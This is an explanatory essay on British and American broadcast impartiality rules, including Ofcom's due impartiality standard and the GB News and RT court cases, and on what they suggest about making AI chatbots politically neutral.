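# What broadcast impartiality regulation teaches about making AI politically neutral

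## What are broadcast impartiality rules, and why compare chatbots with broadcasters?

Broadcast impartiality rules legally require radio and television stations to treat contested political subjects without favouring one side. Britain enforces such rules with fines. The United States had a looser version, the fairness doctrine, from 1949 to 1987, and still has a narrower rule about election candidates. Newspapers in both countries are free to take sides. AI companies and governments now want chatbots to meet a standard similar to the one for broadcasters. The comparison is useful because there have been decades of attempts to write the broadcasting standard down, apply it and defend it in court.

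### Licences, and why newspapers escaped

A broadcasting licence is the state's permission to run a radio or television service for a fixed term, subject to conditions. A regulator, which is a public body with powers set by statute, issues the licence, hears complaints and can punish breaches, in the last resort by revoking the licence. American licences usually run for eight years and the government rarely revokes one, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026).

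Broadcast licensing began as a way to stop stations from interfering with each other's signals. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, a panel that advised the White House in the late 1990s, describes how this happened in the United States. Under a 1912 law, the Commerce Secretary issued a radio licence to any citizen who asked, which caused no problems while there were more frequencies than applicants. By the 1920s stations were drowning each other out, and Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, had no power to stop them.

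Somebody now had to choose who could speak on air. Politicians, educators, labour activists and religious groups feared that commercial owners would shut them out, so they wanted stations to be common carriers that had to sell airtime to anyone, as telephone companies must connect any caller. Station owners wanted editorial control. Congress gave the owners most of what they asked for, in 1927 and again in the Communications Act of 1934, but required them to serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity", a phrase it left undefined. The licensee became a "public trustee" that owed the public something in return for a privilege the state denied to others.

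Broadcasters, unlike newspapers, need frequencies, and there are too few for everyone who wants one. The scarcity rationale holds that the state may therefore regulate broadcast content. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, finding no proof that the shortage had ended. Critics reply that every medium depends on scarce resources and that new outlets have multiplied since the ruling. Defenders point out that applicants still outnumber licences. The Advisory Committee adds that the government created part of the scarcity itself by rejecting common carriage and reserving parts of the spectrum for particular uses.

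Britain has another reason for its rules that does not depend on scarce frequencies. In *'The other side'*, Dawes (2023), writing as chief executive of the British regulator, described them as a protection for audiences and a counterweight to more partial sources of news. That would still make sense with unlimited channels, provided people want somewhere they can expect to hear more than one side. Chatbots use no frequency and hold no broadcasting licence, so the scarcity rationale fits them badly, but the counterweight argument might fit them better.

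### The regulators and a short timeline

Ofcom, the Office of Communications, regulates British television and radio, as well as phones, post, the radio spectrum and online safety (Ofcom, 2025). It licensed more than 2,000 television and radio services when Dawes wrote. Parliament sets Ofcom's duties, and Ofcom turns them into rules in its Broadcasting Code, where Section Five covers impartiality.

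Households fund the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, through an annual fee. It operates under a royal charter, and until 2017 its own governing body made the final decision on complaints about its impartiality. Ofcom, the regulator, extended Section Five to the BBC's broadcasts and on-demand programmes in its *Due impartiality and elections statement*.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American stations, though not the national networks that supply many of their programmes. The law forbids the FCC to censor stations. The president nominates its commissioners and the Senate confirms them. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) listed three commissioners in November 2026: Brendan Carr (the chairman), Olivia Trusty and Anna Gomez (the only Democrat). President Trump nominated Carr and Trusty. President Biden nominated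 Gomez, and renominated Carr in 2023.

- **1941:** The FCC, in its Mayflower decision, tells radio stations not to take sides in controversies, as the media-history site Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule* recounts.
- **1949:** The FCC adopts the fairness doctrine. Stations may now air opinions of their own, but must make room for others.
- **1954:** Parliament allows commercial television in Britain and requires due impartiality from it.
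- **1959:** Congress exempts four kinds of news programme from the equal time rule.
- **1969:** The US Supreme Court upholds the FCC's fairness rules in *Red Lion*.
- **1987:** The FCC abolishes the fairness doctrine.
- **2003:** The Communications Act requires Ofcom to set impartiality standards.
- **2020:** The High Court in London dismisses a challenge to those standards from RT, the Russian state-funded channel, a case that the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys summarise in *The importance of impartiality*.
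- **February 2025:** The High Court quashes two Ofcom decisions against GB News, an opinion-led British channel.
- **January 2026:** The FCC warns talk shows that they cannot rely on equal time exemptions it granted to other programmes.
- **November 2026:** A federal judge blocks the FCC from reviewing the licences of ABC's stations early, finding that the review was probably retaliation for the network's speech.
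- **December 2026:** The High Court upholds a £100,000 impartiality fine on GB News, as RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports.

### Five words that people mix up

Accuracy, impartiality, balance, fairness and neutrality are often used as synonyms, and regulators have not always distinguished between them. While drafting its first Broadcasting Code, Ofcom proposed a principle that programmes should handle controversial matters "accurately, fairly and with an appropriate level of objectivity and even-handedness". The broadcasters Channel 4 and Five responded that rules about "fairness" did not belong in that part of the Code.

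Take an invented case: a half-hour television programme about a council's plan to close a swimming pool.

Accuracy means getting the facts right. If closure would save £400,000 a year and the presenter says £4 million, the programme is inaccurate, however evenly it treats the two sides.

Balance concerns how much time or space each side gets, so it can be measured. A broadcaster could give each side twelve minutes, or divide the time according to how many residents hold each view.

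Impartiality means not favouring a side. If a presenter gave each side twelve minutes but interrupted the council throughout its share, the programme would be balanced but not impartial.

Fairness, in the British sense, is about the people involved. If a swimmer accuses a councillor of taking a developer's money, the broadcaster must give the councillor a chance to answer, even if the answer adds nothing to the argument about the pool.

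Neutrality means having no view, or showing none. A presenter who opens a programme by saying that the pool should stay open is not neutral, but the programme can still comply with the British rules. Ofcom lets presenters outside the news give their opinions on political controversies as long as alternative views are adequately represented.

Dawes says the British standard, due impartiality, is commonly misread as neutrality or equal airtime. Ofcom defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. A programme may therefore give the pool's defenders and the council unequal time without breaching the standard.

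### The fairness doctrine and the equal time rule

In American usage, "fairness" was broader, covering the treatment of issues as well as people. The fairness doctrine was an FCC policy, while the equal time rule is a law passed by Congress, section 315 of the Communications Act, and applies only to candidates. The Supreme Court distinguished the two at the start of its opinion in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), but people still confuse them.

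| | Fairness doctrine | Equal time rule |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A controversial issue of public importance | A candidate's appearance on a station |
| What the station had to do, or must do | Cover such issues and air contrasting views, in a form it chose | Offer comparable time to rivals for the same office |
| News programmes | Included | Exempt since 1959 |
| Status | Abolished in 1987 | In force |

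A station that ran a series attacking a proposed dam, in which no candidate appeared, would have had a problem under the fairness doctrine but not under the equal time rule. If a candidate for mayor makes soup on a cookery show, rivals may claim equal time even if nobody mentions politics, though the show would not have raised a fairness problem.

The news exemptions exist because of a 1959 case in which Lar Daly, an opponent of the Chicago mayor Richard Daley, demanded free airtime after the evening news had shown the mayor at a ceremony. According to the Advisory Committee report, Congress responded by exempting newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and on-the-spot coverage of news events.

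The name "equal time" is misleading. *The FCC and the “Equal Opportunities” Rule* (2026) uses "equal opportunities" instead, because "equal time" suggests that a programme that interviews one candidate must give the same amount of time to the candidate's opponents. The rule also covers only broadcasting. In February 2026 CBS's lawyers told the late-night host Stephen Colbert that he could not broadcast an interview with James Talarico, a Texas politician running for the US Senate. According to Revolutions in Communication, Colbert put it on YouTube instead, where section 315 does not apply.

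### How a chatbot comes to treat politics as it does

Chatbots are even further from the reach of these rules, and their political behaviour arises differently from a station's. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The developer indirectly shapes its answer on the minimum wage, mostly before the user asks, but nobody writes that answer in advance.

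The developer starts with training data, a vast collection of books, websites, news and forum posts, and adjusts the model until it predicts this text well. In learning to predict it, the model also learns the arguments people made about the minimum wage, including roughly how common each one was and the tone in which people wrote it. If the collection leans one way, the model may too.

The developer next trains the model on human ratings. People compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. If raters reward answers that survey both positions, the model will give more of those answers. Raters may also tilt the model toward one side unintentionally, by preferring answers that make that side's case because they find it better expressed.

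Many developers also publish a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. It might include a rule that the model should lay out the main positions on a contested question and withhold any opinion of its own. Developers use these documents to instruct raters and to train the model directly. The model learns to approximate the text rather than executing it like code, so one has to test whether it succeeds.

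The last is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite these in minutes without retraining the model, and another business building on the same model can write its own. The same model can therefore decline to give political opinions in one app and argue for one party's positions in another.

The specification and the system prompt somewhat resemble an editor's instructions to a newsroom. The other two stages, the data and the ratings, have no close equivalent. A slant can enter through either of them without anyone choosing it, so it may not be traceable to anyone's decision.

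### Who wants neutral chatbots, and where the comparison strains

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". Developers have set themselves related goals. In October 2025 OpenAI published a method for measuring political bias in ChatGPT, and in November Anthropic published a test of its Claude models that uses pairs of prompts that differ only in political direction.

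Much of the interest in comparing chatbots with broadcasters comes from the size of their audience. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October, according to an Alphabet figure that PPC Land reported. A few companies now answer political questions for more people than any American network reaches, which is close to the situation that worried the groups lobbying Congress in the 1920s. The legal situation is different, though, because anyone may start a chatbot without asking a regulator for a frequency.

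Two differences weaken the comparison more than the missing licence does. A broadcast is the same for everyone who receives it, and it is on the public record. The GB News fine concerned one programme from February 2024, in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took questions from a studio audience. Ofcom found that he had a "mostly uncontested platform". The channel disagreed, but the regulator, the channel and the judge could all watch the same recording.

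A chatbot writes each answer for one person. The answer varies with the wording of the request, what the user said earlier and chance in how the model picks its words. Usually only the user and the company can see it. A screenshot of a slanted answer shows that the chatbot gave that answer once, but is weak evidence of what it told everybody else.

The other difference is that a chatbot's user chooses the question, while broadcasters pick their subjects and guests and can make up for a one-sided programme with another. GB News told the court that it had planned a series with other party leaders, and that Labour put its part on hold once Ofcom announced its investigation. Mrs Justice Collins Rice said "There was no plan B", as quoted by RadioToday, and held that the channel should have made other arrangements.

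A broadcaster can balance one programme with a second, but a chatbot company cannot decide what a user asks next. Someone who asks for the best case against immigration may never ask for the case in favour, and has every right not to. A one-sided answer gives that person what they asked for, but the same answer would be slanted if they had asked whether immigration is good for the country.

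## What does "due impartiality" require in Britain, and how is it judged?

The Communications Act 2003 requires due impartiality but does not define it. Ofcom defines the term and decides whether a broadcaster has met the requirement.

Section 319 of the Act requires Ofcom to set standards for programmes. Baxter (2023), Ofcom's standards director, summarises those on impartiality in *Adam Baxter Slides for Spring Conference 2023*. Television and radio must present news with due impartiality and report it with due accuracy. Other programmes must preserve due impartiality when they cover political or industrial controversy or current public policy. Section 320 requires broadcasters to keep their own opinions on those subjects out of their programmes, and requires television and national radio to treat the subjects with due impartiality. Local radio has the lighter duty of not giving undue prominence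 to the views of particular people or organisations.

The Broadcasting Code sets out these duties in thirteen rules. Ofcom's *Section Five* cites the European Convention on Human Rights alongside the Act, because Ofcom must take the right to freedom of expression into account whenever it applies the rules. Ofcom published its *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) in March 2025 and revised the passages on politicians in October. The notes explain how Ofcom usually interprets each rule and list earlier decisions, but Ofcom still considers each case on its facts.

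### What "due" does

"Due" sets how much impartiality a particular programme needs, and the amount can go up as well as down. Ofcom lists five things that affect it:

- the subject
- the type of programme
- the channel
- what the audience is likely to expect
- how clearly the broadcaster has signalled the programme's content and approach

A historical drama normally needs less impartiality than a serious documentary about a live controversy, because audiences expect less, though the rules can apply to drama, comedy and even cinema films shown on television. A foreign subject may need less than a British one, but Ofcom still expects impartiality about an American presidential election. Signposting a programme as one commentator's opinions helps, because audiences adjust their expectations, but the programme can still breach the rules.

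Equal time would be a poor substitute for due impartiality because it assumes a fixed number of sides that each deserve the same amount of time. Many questions have three or four sides, or a side that hardly anybody supports. Ofcom does not require programmes to include every argument, or always a directly opposing one, and they need not always air a view that contradicts established fact. Writing as Ofcom's broadcasting director, Walsh (2023) said in *Ofcom letter to the Daily Telegraph regarding due impartiality* that the standard was not a "mathematical construct".

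This reading is older than Ofcom. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* required the regulator at the time to state in its rules that broadcasters did not owe "absolute neutrality on every issue" and could side with democracy. A presenter did not have to stay neutral, for example, on whether Britain should hold elections.

### News, and who may present it

Rule 5.1 covers news on any subject, so a report on a football club's finances must meet it even if no politician has commented on the club. The rule does not require newsrooms to find an opposing view for every story. If an item criticises a company, the newsroom should consider whether to report the company's answer, or its refusal to give one. Journalists may interpret events, but Ofcom advises care with unqualified statements about contentious points, such as statistics that people can interpret in more than one way. Rule 5.2 says that broadcasters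 should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air.

Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes, unless there is an exceptional editorial justification and the broadcaster discloses their political allegiance. Ofcom (2025) explained in October that "exceptional" means circumstances the broadcaster could not control or foresee. *Ofcom clarifies rules on politicians presenting news* (Antoniou, 2025) gives the example of a security lockdown during a live bulletin that leaves a visiting MP as the only person in the studio, and the MP reads a short, verified safety message with a party label on screen. Ofcom also added members of the House of Lords and party representatives to its definition of a politician, and removed activists.

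The ban on politicians as presenters in Rule 5.3 applies only to news programmes. Politicians may present current affairs shows unless they are standing in an election that is under way or about to start. Neither Parliament nor Ofcom has defined news. Ofcom looks mostly at format. It treats a newsreader speaking to the audience, a list of short stories and reports from correspondents as signs of news, and long interviews and discussion as signs of current affairs. In February 2025 the High Court held that a programme cannot legally be both. If a politician reads a news story in the middle of a current affairs show, Rule 5.3 does not apply but Rule 5.1 does, and Ofcom would take into account the presenter's job and known position on the story.

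### Controversy, opinion and "major" matters

Rules 5.4 to 5.13 apply to fewer subjects but to every kind of programme. They cover matters of political or industrial controversy, meaning those that politicians, industry or the media are debating. They also cover matters of current public policy, where a government or other public body is discussing a policy or has decided on it, even if nobody disputes it. A passing mention of such a matter does not trigger the rules. A channel covering a foreign war is still covering a controversy even if nearly all its viewers take the same side.

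Rule 5.4 bars the licensee, its company officers and the people with editorial responsibility for the service from giving their views on these subjects on air, even if they call the views personal. It exempts speeches in a legislature or court and opinions about broadcasting services. A television proprietor who attacked the government on air, as a newspaper proprietor can on a front page, would break the rule however many opponents the channel invited to reply.

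Rule 5.5 contains the general duty to preserve due impartiality on these subjects. Rule 5.7 forbids misrepresenting views or facts, so a producer cannot edit an opponent's interview until the argument no longer makes sense and then count it as the alternative view. Rule 5.8 requires presenters to disclose any personal interest that would call the programme's impartiality into question. For example, a presenter who rents out flats should say so before discussing rent controls.

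Rule 5.9 lets presenters outside the news give their opinions, provided that alternative views appear in the same programme or elsewhere in its series. Presenters must not use their regular appearances to promote their own views in a way that compromises due impartiality. Phone-ins must encourage alternative views and must not exclude them. Ofcom adds that a presenter should not bring in opposing views only to dismiss them. Rule 5.10 requires broadcasters to tell the audience at the start that a programme is a personal view, although radio phone-in hosts who are well-known personalities are exempt unless it is unclear that they are giving personal views.

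The duty is stricter for "major" matters, which are generally those of national and often international importance, or of similar importance within a smaller broadcast area. For these, Rules 5.11 and 5.12 require an appropriately wide range of significant views, each given due weight, in the programme itself or in clearly linked and timely programmes. These rules apply separately from the ban on politicians presenting news. Ofcom did not pursue one GB News programme from March 2023 under that ban, but found it in breach of the rules on major matters.

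Rules 5.5 to 5.12 do not apply to most local radio. Rule 5.13 requires only that a local station avoid undue prominence, meaning a significant imbalance of views across everything it broadcasts on an issue within an appropriate period. A single programme that presents only one viewpoint therefore does not breach the rule on its own.

### Linked programmes and missing guests

A broadcaster can achieve due impartiality over a series of programmes, but Ofcom defines "series" too narrowly for a channel to claim that its output is balanced overall. The programmes must be on the same service, have an editorial link, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and aim at a similar audience. A drama followed by a debate about it can qualify. A single programme at three in the morning would almost certainly not balance one broadcast at eight in the evening.

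Broadcasters should normally tell the audience on air that the programmes are linked. For some series, the 1990 Act required the regulator's rules to go further and make the broadcaster announce the dates and times of the other programmes when the first one went out, or give notice another way if that was impracticable. Both requirements are meant to ensure that viewers who have seen only one side of the argument know that there is another and how to find it.

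People who would put the other side often refuse to appear. An invitation that they decline does not discharge the broadcaster's duty, which would otherwise let any politician stop a programme by staying at home, or let a lazy producer send one email and give up. Ofcom accepts several substitutes:

- The interviewer challenges the guest harder, or puts the missing arguments as questions.
- The presenter summarises the other view objectively and in context.
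- Another contributor makes the case.
- The programme draws on the absent person's or organisation's public statements.

In news, telling the audience that the programme has asked for a response can help too. None of these techniques is compulsory, because Ofcom leaves the choice to the broadcaster.

### The BBC's own version

The BBC must obey Section Five and also has its own Editorial Guidelines. The 2019 edition defined "due" much as Ofcom does, as adequate and appropriate to the output, and repeated the 1990 Act's point about absolute neutrality. The main difference is that Ofcom's special rules cover political controversy and public policy, while the BBC, in a passage that Leducate quotes, says it "goes further than that" and applies due impartiality to all subjects. A BBC documentary about a quarrel between art historians must therefore be duly impartial, even though no policy is at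 stake.

The BBC also restricts what some of its people say off air. The University of Surrey's *What Do We Mean By 'Impartiality'?* discusses the case of Gary Lineker, whom the BBC asked to step back from presenting sport over tweets opposing the government's approach to immigration. Managers considered the tweets a breach of the BBC's social media guidance. Ofcom's programme rules would not have covered them.

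The BBC's new guidelines replaced the 2019 edition on 1 September 2025. They moved impartiality ahead of accuracy as the BBC's first priority, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Ofcom still requires due accuracy in news, so the new chapter order does not allow a programme to be even-handed but inaccurate.

Ofcom's authority over the BBC is also growing. A December 2025 update to the BBC's agreement with the government requires Ofcom to write standards for the BBC's online material. Ofcom's draft *BBC Online Material Code* would include the special impartiality requirements, and its *Consultation* (2026) on the draft closed in August.

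### One phone-in, several verdicts

Suppose the government has announced an annual tax on second homes and the main opposition party has promised to scrap it. A national radio station devotes an hour of its morning phone-in to the tax. The presenter, a former newspaper columnist known for her opinions, opens by calling the tax spiteful. Eight of the ten callers who get on air agree with her. She lets the two who disagree finish, puts the Treasury's main argument to three of the eight, and reads out a minister's statement in full.

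The station is national, so Rules 5.5 to 5.12 apply. A phone-in built on discussion is not a news programme, so the presenter may give her opinion. The tax is a controversial public policy, and Ofcom would probably treat it as a major one because it affects the whole country. The programme must therefore include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight, unless the station does this across linked programmes. It includes the minister's case, two supporters and some real questions. Ofcom does not require equal numbers of callers on each side, so the programme probably complies.

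Now change one fact at a time, starting from the original programme in each case.

Without the two supporters, the statement and the Treasury's argument, nobody would have spoken for the tax, and the station would have been in breach. It could not have blamed the callers, because Ofcom expects broadcasters to have systems for this situation. It should not have "manufactured" supporters either, but the producer could have told the presenter to argue the other side for five minutes.

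If the supporters do get through, but she laughs at them and uses each call to restart her own monologue, the result probably flips even though the number of callers is the same, because she airs the opposing view only to dismiss it.

If the minister refuses to appear, that makes no difference, because the statement already puts the government's case. Without the statement, the refusal would not excuse the broadcaster for leaving that case out.

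The station might still comply if it kept supporters off Monday's programme but gave them Tuesday's, at the same hour, and told Monday's listeners to expect it. The programmes would then be linked and timely. The station would lose its best argument for compliance if Tuesday's programme moved to three in the morning.

If the presenter were an MP, she could still host the phone-in, except while standing in an election. She could not read the station's separate lunchtime news programme without an exceptional reason. If she were a director of the company that holds the licence, her opening remark would breach Rule 5.4, however many opposing callers the programme included.

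On a local station, the version with no supporters might pass, because Ofcom would consider everything the station had broadcast about the tax. The special rules would not apply to either version if the subject were the window tax, which Parliament abolished in 1851, though they might if a caller used it to attack the present chancellor.

### Is "adequate or appropriate" too vague?

A producer could know all these rules and still be unsure whether one supporter, or a less persuasive statement, would have been enough in the original programme. Broadcasters must provide adequate impartiality, but they find out what was adequate only after the programme has gone out, from Ofcom, which can punish them. Cautious stations may therefore drop the subject, and bolder ones may go as far as they think Ofcom will tolerate.

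Taking the audience's perceptions into account makes the problem worse. In discussing the BBC, *Documentary* raises the questions of whether everyone's perception counts equally and whether any broadcaster can avoid seeming partial to somebody.

In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, Barnett (2026), a professor who advises Parliament on broadcasting, argues that the law is clear but Ofcom reads it too loosely, letting GB News put up the occasional left-of-centre guest as a "punchball". Ofcom says it can accommodate opinion-led programmes if they include an appropriate range of alternative views. The law's few words on impartiality give little guidance when the regulator and an adviser to Parliament can disagree about whether most of a channel's evening schedule complies.

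Walsh replies that some 2,000 services should not all have to achieve impartiality in the same way. The stronger argument for flexibility is that a mechanical rule, such as equal time, would have bad effects. It would have required the phone-in to find three more supporters even if no more rang, which would encourage broadcasters to fake them. It would also have allowed the presenter to sneer through every supportive call, as long as both sides got the same amount of time.

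Someone would also have to decide which sides get a share. Ofcom's election rules once had a category of "larger parties". In 2016 Ofcom proposed removing it and letting broadcasters decide from evidence of past or current support, with parties able to appeal. Before the May 2026 elections, Ofcom gave broadcasters a digest of election results and opinion polls, according to its *Programme guidance*. The law firm Wiggin's *Broadcasting during elections* describes the resulting test as an "appropriate level of coverage" based on that support. Broadcasters still have to judge what is "appropriate", but they can cite numbers when someone challenges their decision.

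The ban on politicians presenting news is the closest thing in Section Five to a mechanical rule, but people still argue about what counts as a news programme. Barnett cites an analysis of a week of GB News's evening programmes by two former Ofcom executives, Stewart Purvis and Chris Banatvala, in which 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day. He calls the line between news and current affairs contrived and says it does not exist in law. The High Court's 2025 ruling contradicts him on the law. Still, the figures show that the line is a poor guide to a programme's subject matter, since a channel can have politicians present the day's news all evening in a discussion format.

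Ofcom considered extending the ban to news in any type of programme. Many who responded to its consultation feared that this would cause uncertainty and effectively ban politicians from presenting anything, and Ofcom kept the existing wording.

All this is a good case against equal time, but a weaker one for leaving "adequate" as loosely defined as it is. Ofcom already gives firm answers in marginal cases, such as the owner's opinions, an absent guest or a programme at three in the morning. It could give more of them in central cases, for instance by saying how it would judge a nightly show whose presenter always takes the same side. Broadcasters have not pressed to be rid of the standard. Ofcom's *Politicians presenting news consultation* quotes the High Court's finding that industry responses to a 2007 discussion paper overwhelmingly favoured keeping due impartiality, though GB News did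 not start broadcasting until 2021.

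## What has happened when the British rules were enforced and challenged?

Ofcom has usually won when broadcasters challenged its impartiality decisions in court. Judges upheld its findings against RT, the Russian state-funded channel, and its finding against GB News over the programme with Rishi Sunak. GB News won a separate case in February 2025, the first of its kind that Ofcom had lost, according to the law firm CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review*. Enforcement has been slow. The shortest of the three cases took just under two years from broadcast to judgment, and the longest took more than three and a half. Some critics accuse Ofcom of persecuting GB News, while others say it barely regulates the channel.

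### From complaint to court

A case can go through six stages:

1. A viewer or listener complains, or Ofcom finds the programme through its own monitoring.
2. Ofcom assesses whether the programme raises a substantive issue under the Broadcasting Code. If not, the case ends.
3. Ofcom investigates. It asks the broadcaster for comments, sends it a provisional decision called a Preliminary View, and considers the reply, sometimes at a hearing.
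4. Ofcom publishes its decision and reasons in its Broadcast and On Demand Bulletin. A breach may have no further consequence.
5. If the breach seems serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless, Ofcom considers a sanction. This is a second procedure, with its own preliminary view and another chance for the broadcaster to respond.
6. The broadcaster can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether Ofcom acted lawfully. Complainants can do the same if Ofcom declines to act.

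*Sanction*, Ofcom's 2024 decision to fine GB News, lists the regulator's powers over a channel with GB News's type of licence. Ofcom can order the channel to broadcast a correction or a statement of Ofcom's findings, and can forbid it to repeat the programme. It can fine the channel up to £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, for each contravention. It must revoke the licence if a breach would justify revocation and the channel does not put the breach right.

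Broadcasters' replies can change Ofcom's findings. Ofcom investigated ten RT programmes in 2018, provisionally found nine in breach, and reduced that number to seven after a hearing.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to what Ofcom will do. More than 500 people complained about the Sunak programme (Stanley, 2026, *A fine old mess*), and Ofcom fined GB News. More than 21,000 complained about 11 programmes on TalkTV, another opinion-led channel, but Ofcom investigated only one of them, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). Good Law Project, which campaigns by bringing legal cases, had publicised those programmes, which probably increased the number of complaints.

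### RT and the viewers who already knew the other side

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia. Two weeks later RT broadcast the first of the seven programmes that the High Court considered in *RT v Ofcom* (2020). In two of them, George Galloway discussed the poisoning on his talk show. Four concerned the American government's role in Syria. The last was a news item that accused Ukraine's government of glorifying Nazism and failing to protect Roma people. Ofcom fined RT £200,000 and ordered it to broadcast a summary of the findings.

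RT accepted that the programmes, except for the Ukraine item, were partial when judged on their own. It argued that viewers already knew the opposing view because almost every other British outlet was reporting it, which RT called the "dominant media narrative". Punishing a channel for leaving out what everyone had heard, it said, protected nobody and so violated RT's right to freedom of expression.

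That right comes from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may restrict it by law where necessary in a democratic society to protect, among other things, "the rights of others". The judges therefore had to say whose rights were at stake. In the Court of Appeal's *RT v. Ofcom* (2021), Sir Geoffrey Vos said these others were RT's viewers and the general public, who have an interest in hearing competing views before they debate and vote.

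The courts then asked whether the restriction was proportionate. The High Court considered it modest because due impartiality applies only to broadcasting and to a limited range of subjects. The requirement bans no opinion, and it lets the broadcaster decide how to include alternative views. RT could also put the same programmes online without balancing them.

Online viewing also supports RT's argument, since the rule protects people less if they can watch the unbalanced version on a phone. The High Court replied that broadcasting still had unrivalled reach and immediacy. In October 2021 the Court of Appeal cited Ofcom research that put television narrowly ahead as a news source, used by 79% of people compared with 73% for the internet. Neither court had to decide how long broadcasting would keep its advantage, because RT did not challenge the regime itself.

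Both courts rejected the "dominant media narrative" argument. Vos doubted that all of RT's viewers knew that narrative, since people who sought out a Russian perspective might also find it on social media and hear little else. The High Court objected on practical grounds that a channel relying on its rivals' coverage would have to follow all of it, and its obligations would change with each new broadcast. Compliance would depend on luck, and the uncertainty would have a chilling effect.

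RT's best argument was that Ofcom had not analysed how missing the opposing view would harm viewers, and that at most a few thousand people had watched. Vos accepted both points but held that Ofcom could judge the harm by how partial the programmes were. He had watched them and found that they mentioned opposing views only with sarcasm or ridicule. He called his point about social media well known and cited no evidence for it, so the ruling rests more on Parliament's choice than on proof that anybody was misled.

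RT also pointed out that Ofcom had never called the programmes inaccurate. Ofcom answered that it could not check the claims about Ukraine. The High Court agreed, and said this made it more important for viewers to hear the Ukrainian government's response. Impartiality rules can therefore be of some use when a regulator cannot establish the facts.

The High Court had held that another programme on the same channel counted as relevant context only if the broadcaster had clearly linked it to the first. In the Court of Appeal, Vos corrected this and held that programmes shown just before or after could also count, though with less weight. Unlinked programmes at other times could not, because it would be a matter of chance whether a viewer saw them.

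The same court later upheld a £125,000 fine on another broadcaster, Star China, for similar reasons. Press Gazette reported that the court understood why Ofcom would not want broadcasters to think they could escape a penalty by forfeiting their licence.

### An MP reads the news

On 9 May 2023 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, read out breaking news on his GB News show, *State of the Nation*, that a jury had found that Donald Trump sexually abused and defamed the writer E Jean Carroll. On 13 June he interviewed a GB News correspondent who was at the scene of a fatal stabbing in Nottingham.

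Ofcom ruled in March 2024 that both programmes, and three presented by two other Conservative MPs, had broken the rules. It reasoned in *GB News Decisions Five Broadcast Standards Decisions* (2024) that politicians represent a party or position, so a channel that uses one as a presenter must not let them act as a newsreader, interviewer or reporter. Ofcom cleared a sixth programme, in which Rees-Mogg had reported as an eyewitness to a security incident at Buckingham Palace, because nobody could have foreseen the incident.

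GB News objected that Ofcom had found nothing partial in what the presenters said. It argued, as quoted by Press Gazette, that the test had changed from whether a programme was impartial to "Could someone think it might not be?"

The High Court quashed the two Rees-Mogg decisions in February 2025. According to Tobitt (2025), in *GB News wins Ofcom judicial review*, Mrs Justice Collins Rice reasoned that Rule 5.3, which bans politicians from presenting news, covers only "news programmes". Ofcom had applied it to a current affairs programme that contained news. The judge asked how one programme could be both news and current affairs, since politicians may present current affairs but not news.

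That left Rule 5.1, which requires news in any form to be duly impartial. It does not mention politicians or require exceptional justification. Ofcom would have had to consider everything about the item rather than presume that an MP's presence made it partial. Ofcom and GB News agreed that the content of both programmes was impartial, so Ofcom had little basis for finding a breach.

Ofcom's concern was reasonable. An MP who reads the news may have a stake in the story, and viewers cannot see what the MP or the producers chose to leave out. But Ofcom's rule covered only news programmes. In *Ofcom's Update on politicians as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters (2025)*, the regulator withdrew its other decisions of this kind against GB News and dropped its open investigations. It then consulted on a wider ban and decided against one.

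### The programme with no follow-up

GB News broadcast the Sunak programme at eight in the evening on 12 February 2024, when an election was widely expected that year. Ofcom decided that a prime minister answering questions about his government's record was a major matter of political controversy and public policy, so the stricter rules for such matters applied. It found that neither the programme nor any linked one gave enough weight to other views, and that GB News should have taken more care over a programme with such obvious risks.

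GB News argued that a programme with Labour would have provided the other views. Collins Rice, who had ruled for the channel 21 months earlier, rejected that argument on 4 December 2026. The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026) quotes the court's summary, which lists three considerations: the approaching election, the "high profile open party-political platform" that Sunak had received, and the lack of sufficient alternative views in that programme or any later one.

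After remarking that there was "no plan B", the judge said, "In the result, there was a failure to maintain a duly impartial outcome", RadioToday reported. The duty concerns what the channel broadcasts, so good intentions do not satisfy it. A channel may balance one programme with another, but it takes the risk that the second is never broadcast.

GB News makes a serious argument that Ofcom caused the problem. In a statement that Stanley reproduces, its chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, said that Ofcom had undermined "well-advanced arrangements" with Labour by opening its investigation without first asking for background information. If so, Ofcom helped to prevent a programme and then punished GB News for not broadcasting it. Stanley thinks that nobody can know what was planned without evidence from Labour. Even on GB News's account, though, the investigation did not stop the channel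 from inviting another party, discussing Sunak's answers, or having a presenter press him during the programme.

The court dismissed the challenge to the breach decision and refused permission to challenge the fine, according to *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth* (Crane, 2026), a notice from the chambers whose barristers acted on both sides. GB News said it was considering an appeal. It also said that Ofcom and the court had accepted that the format could in principle comply with the Code, and that it would bring the programme back in 2027.

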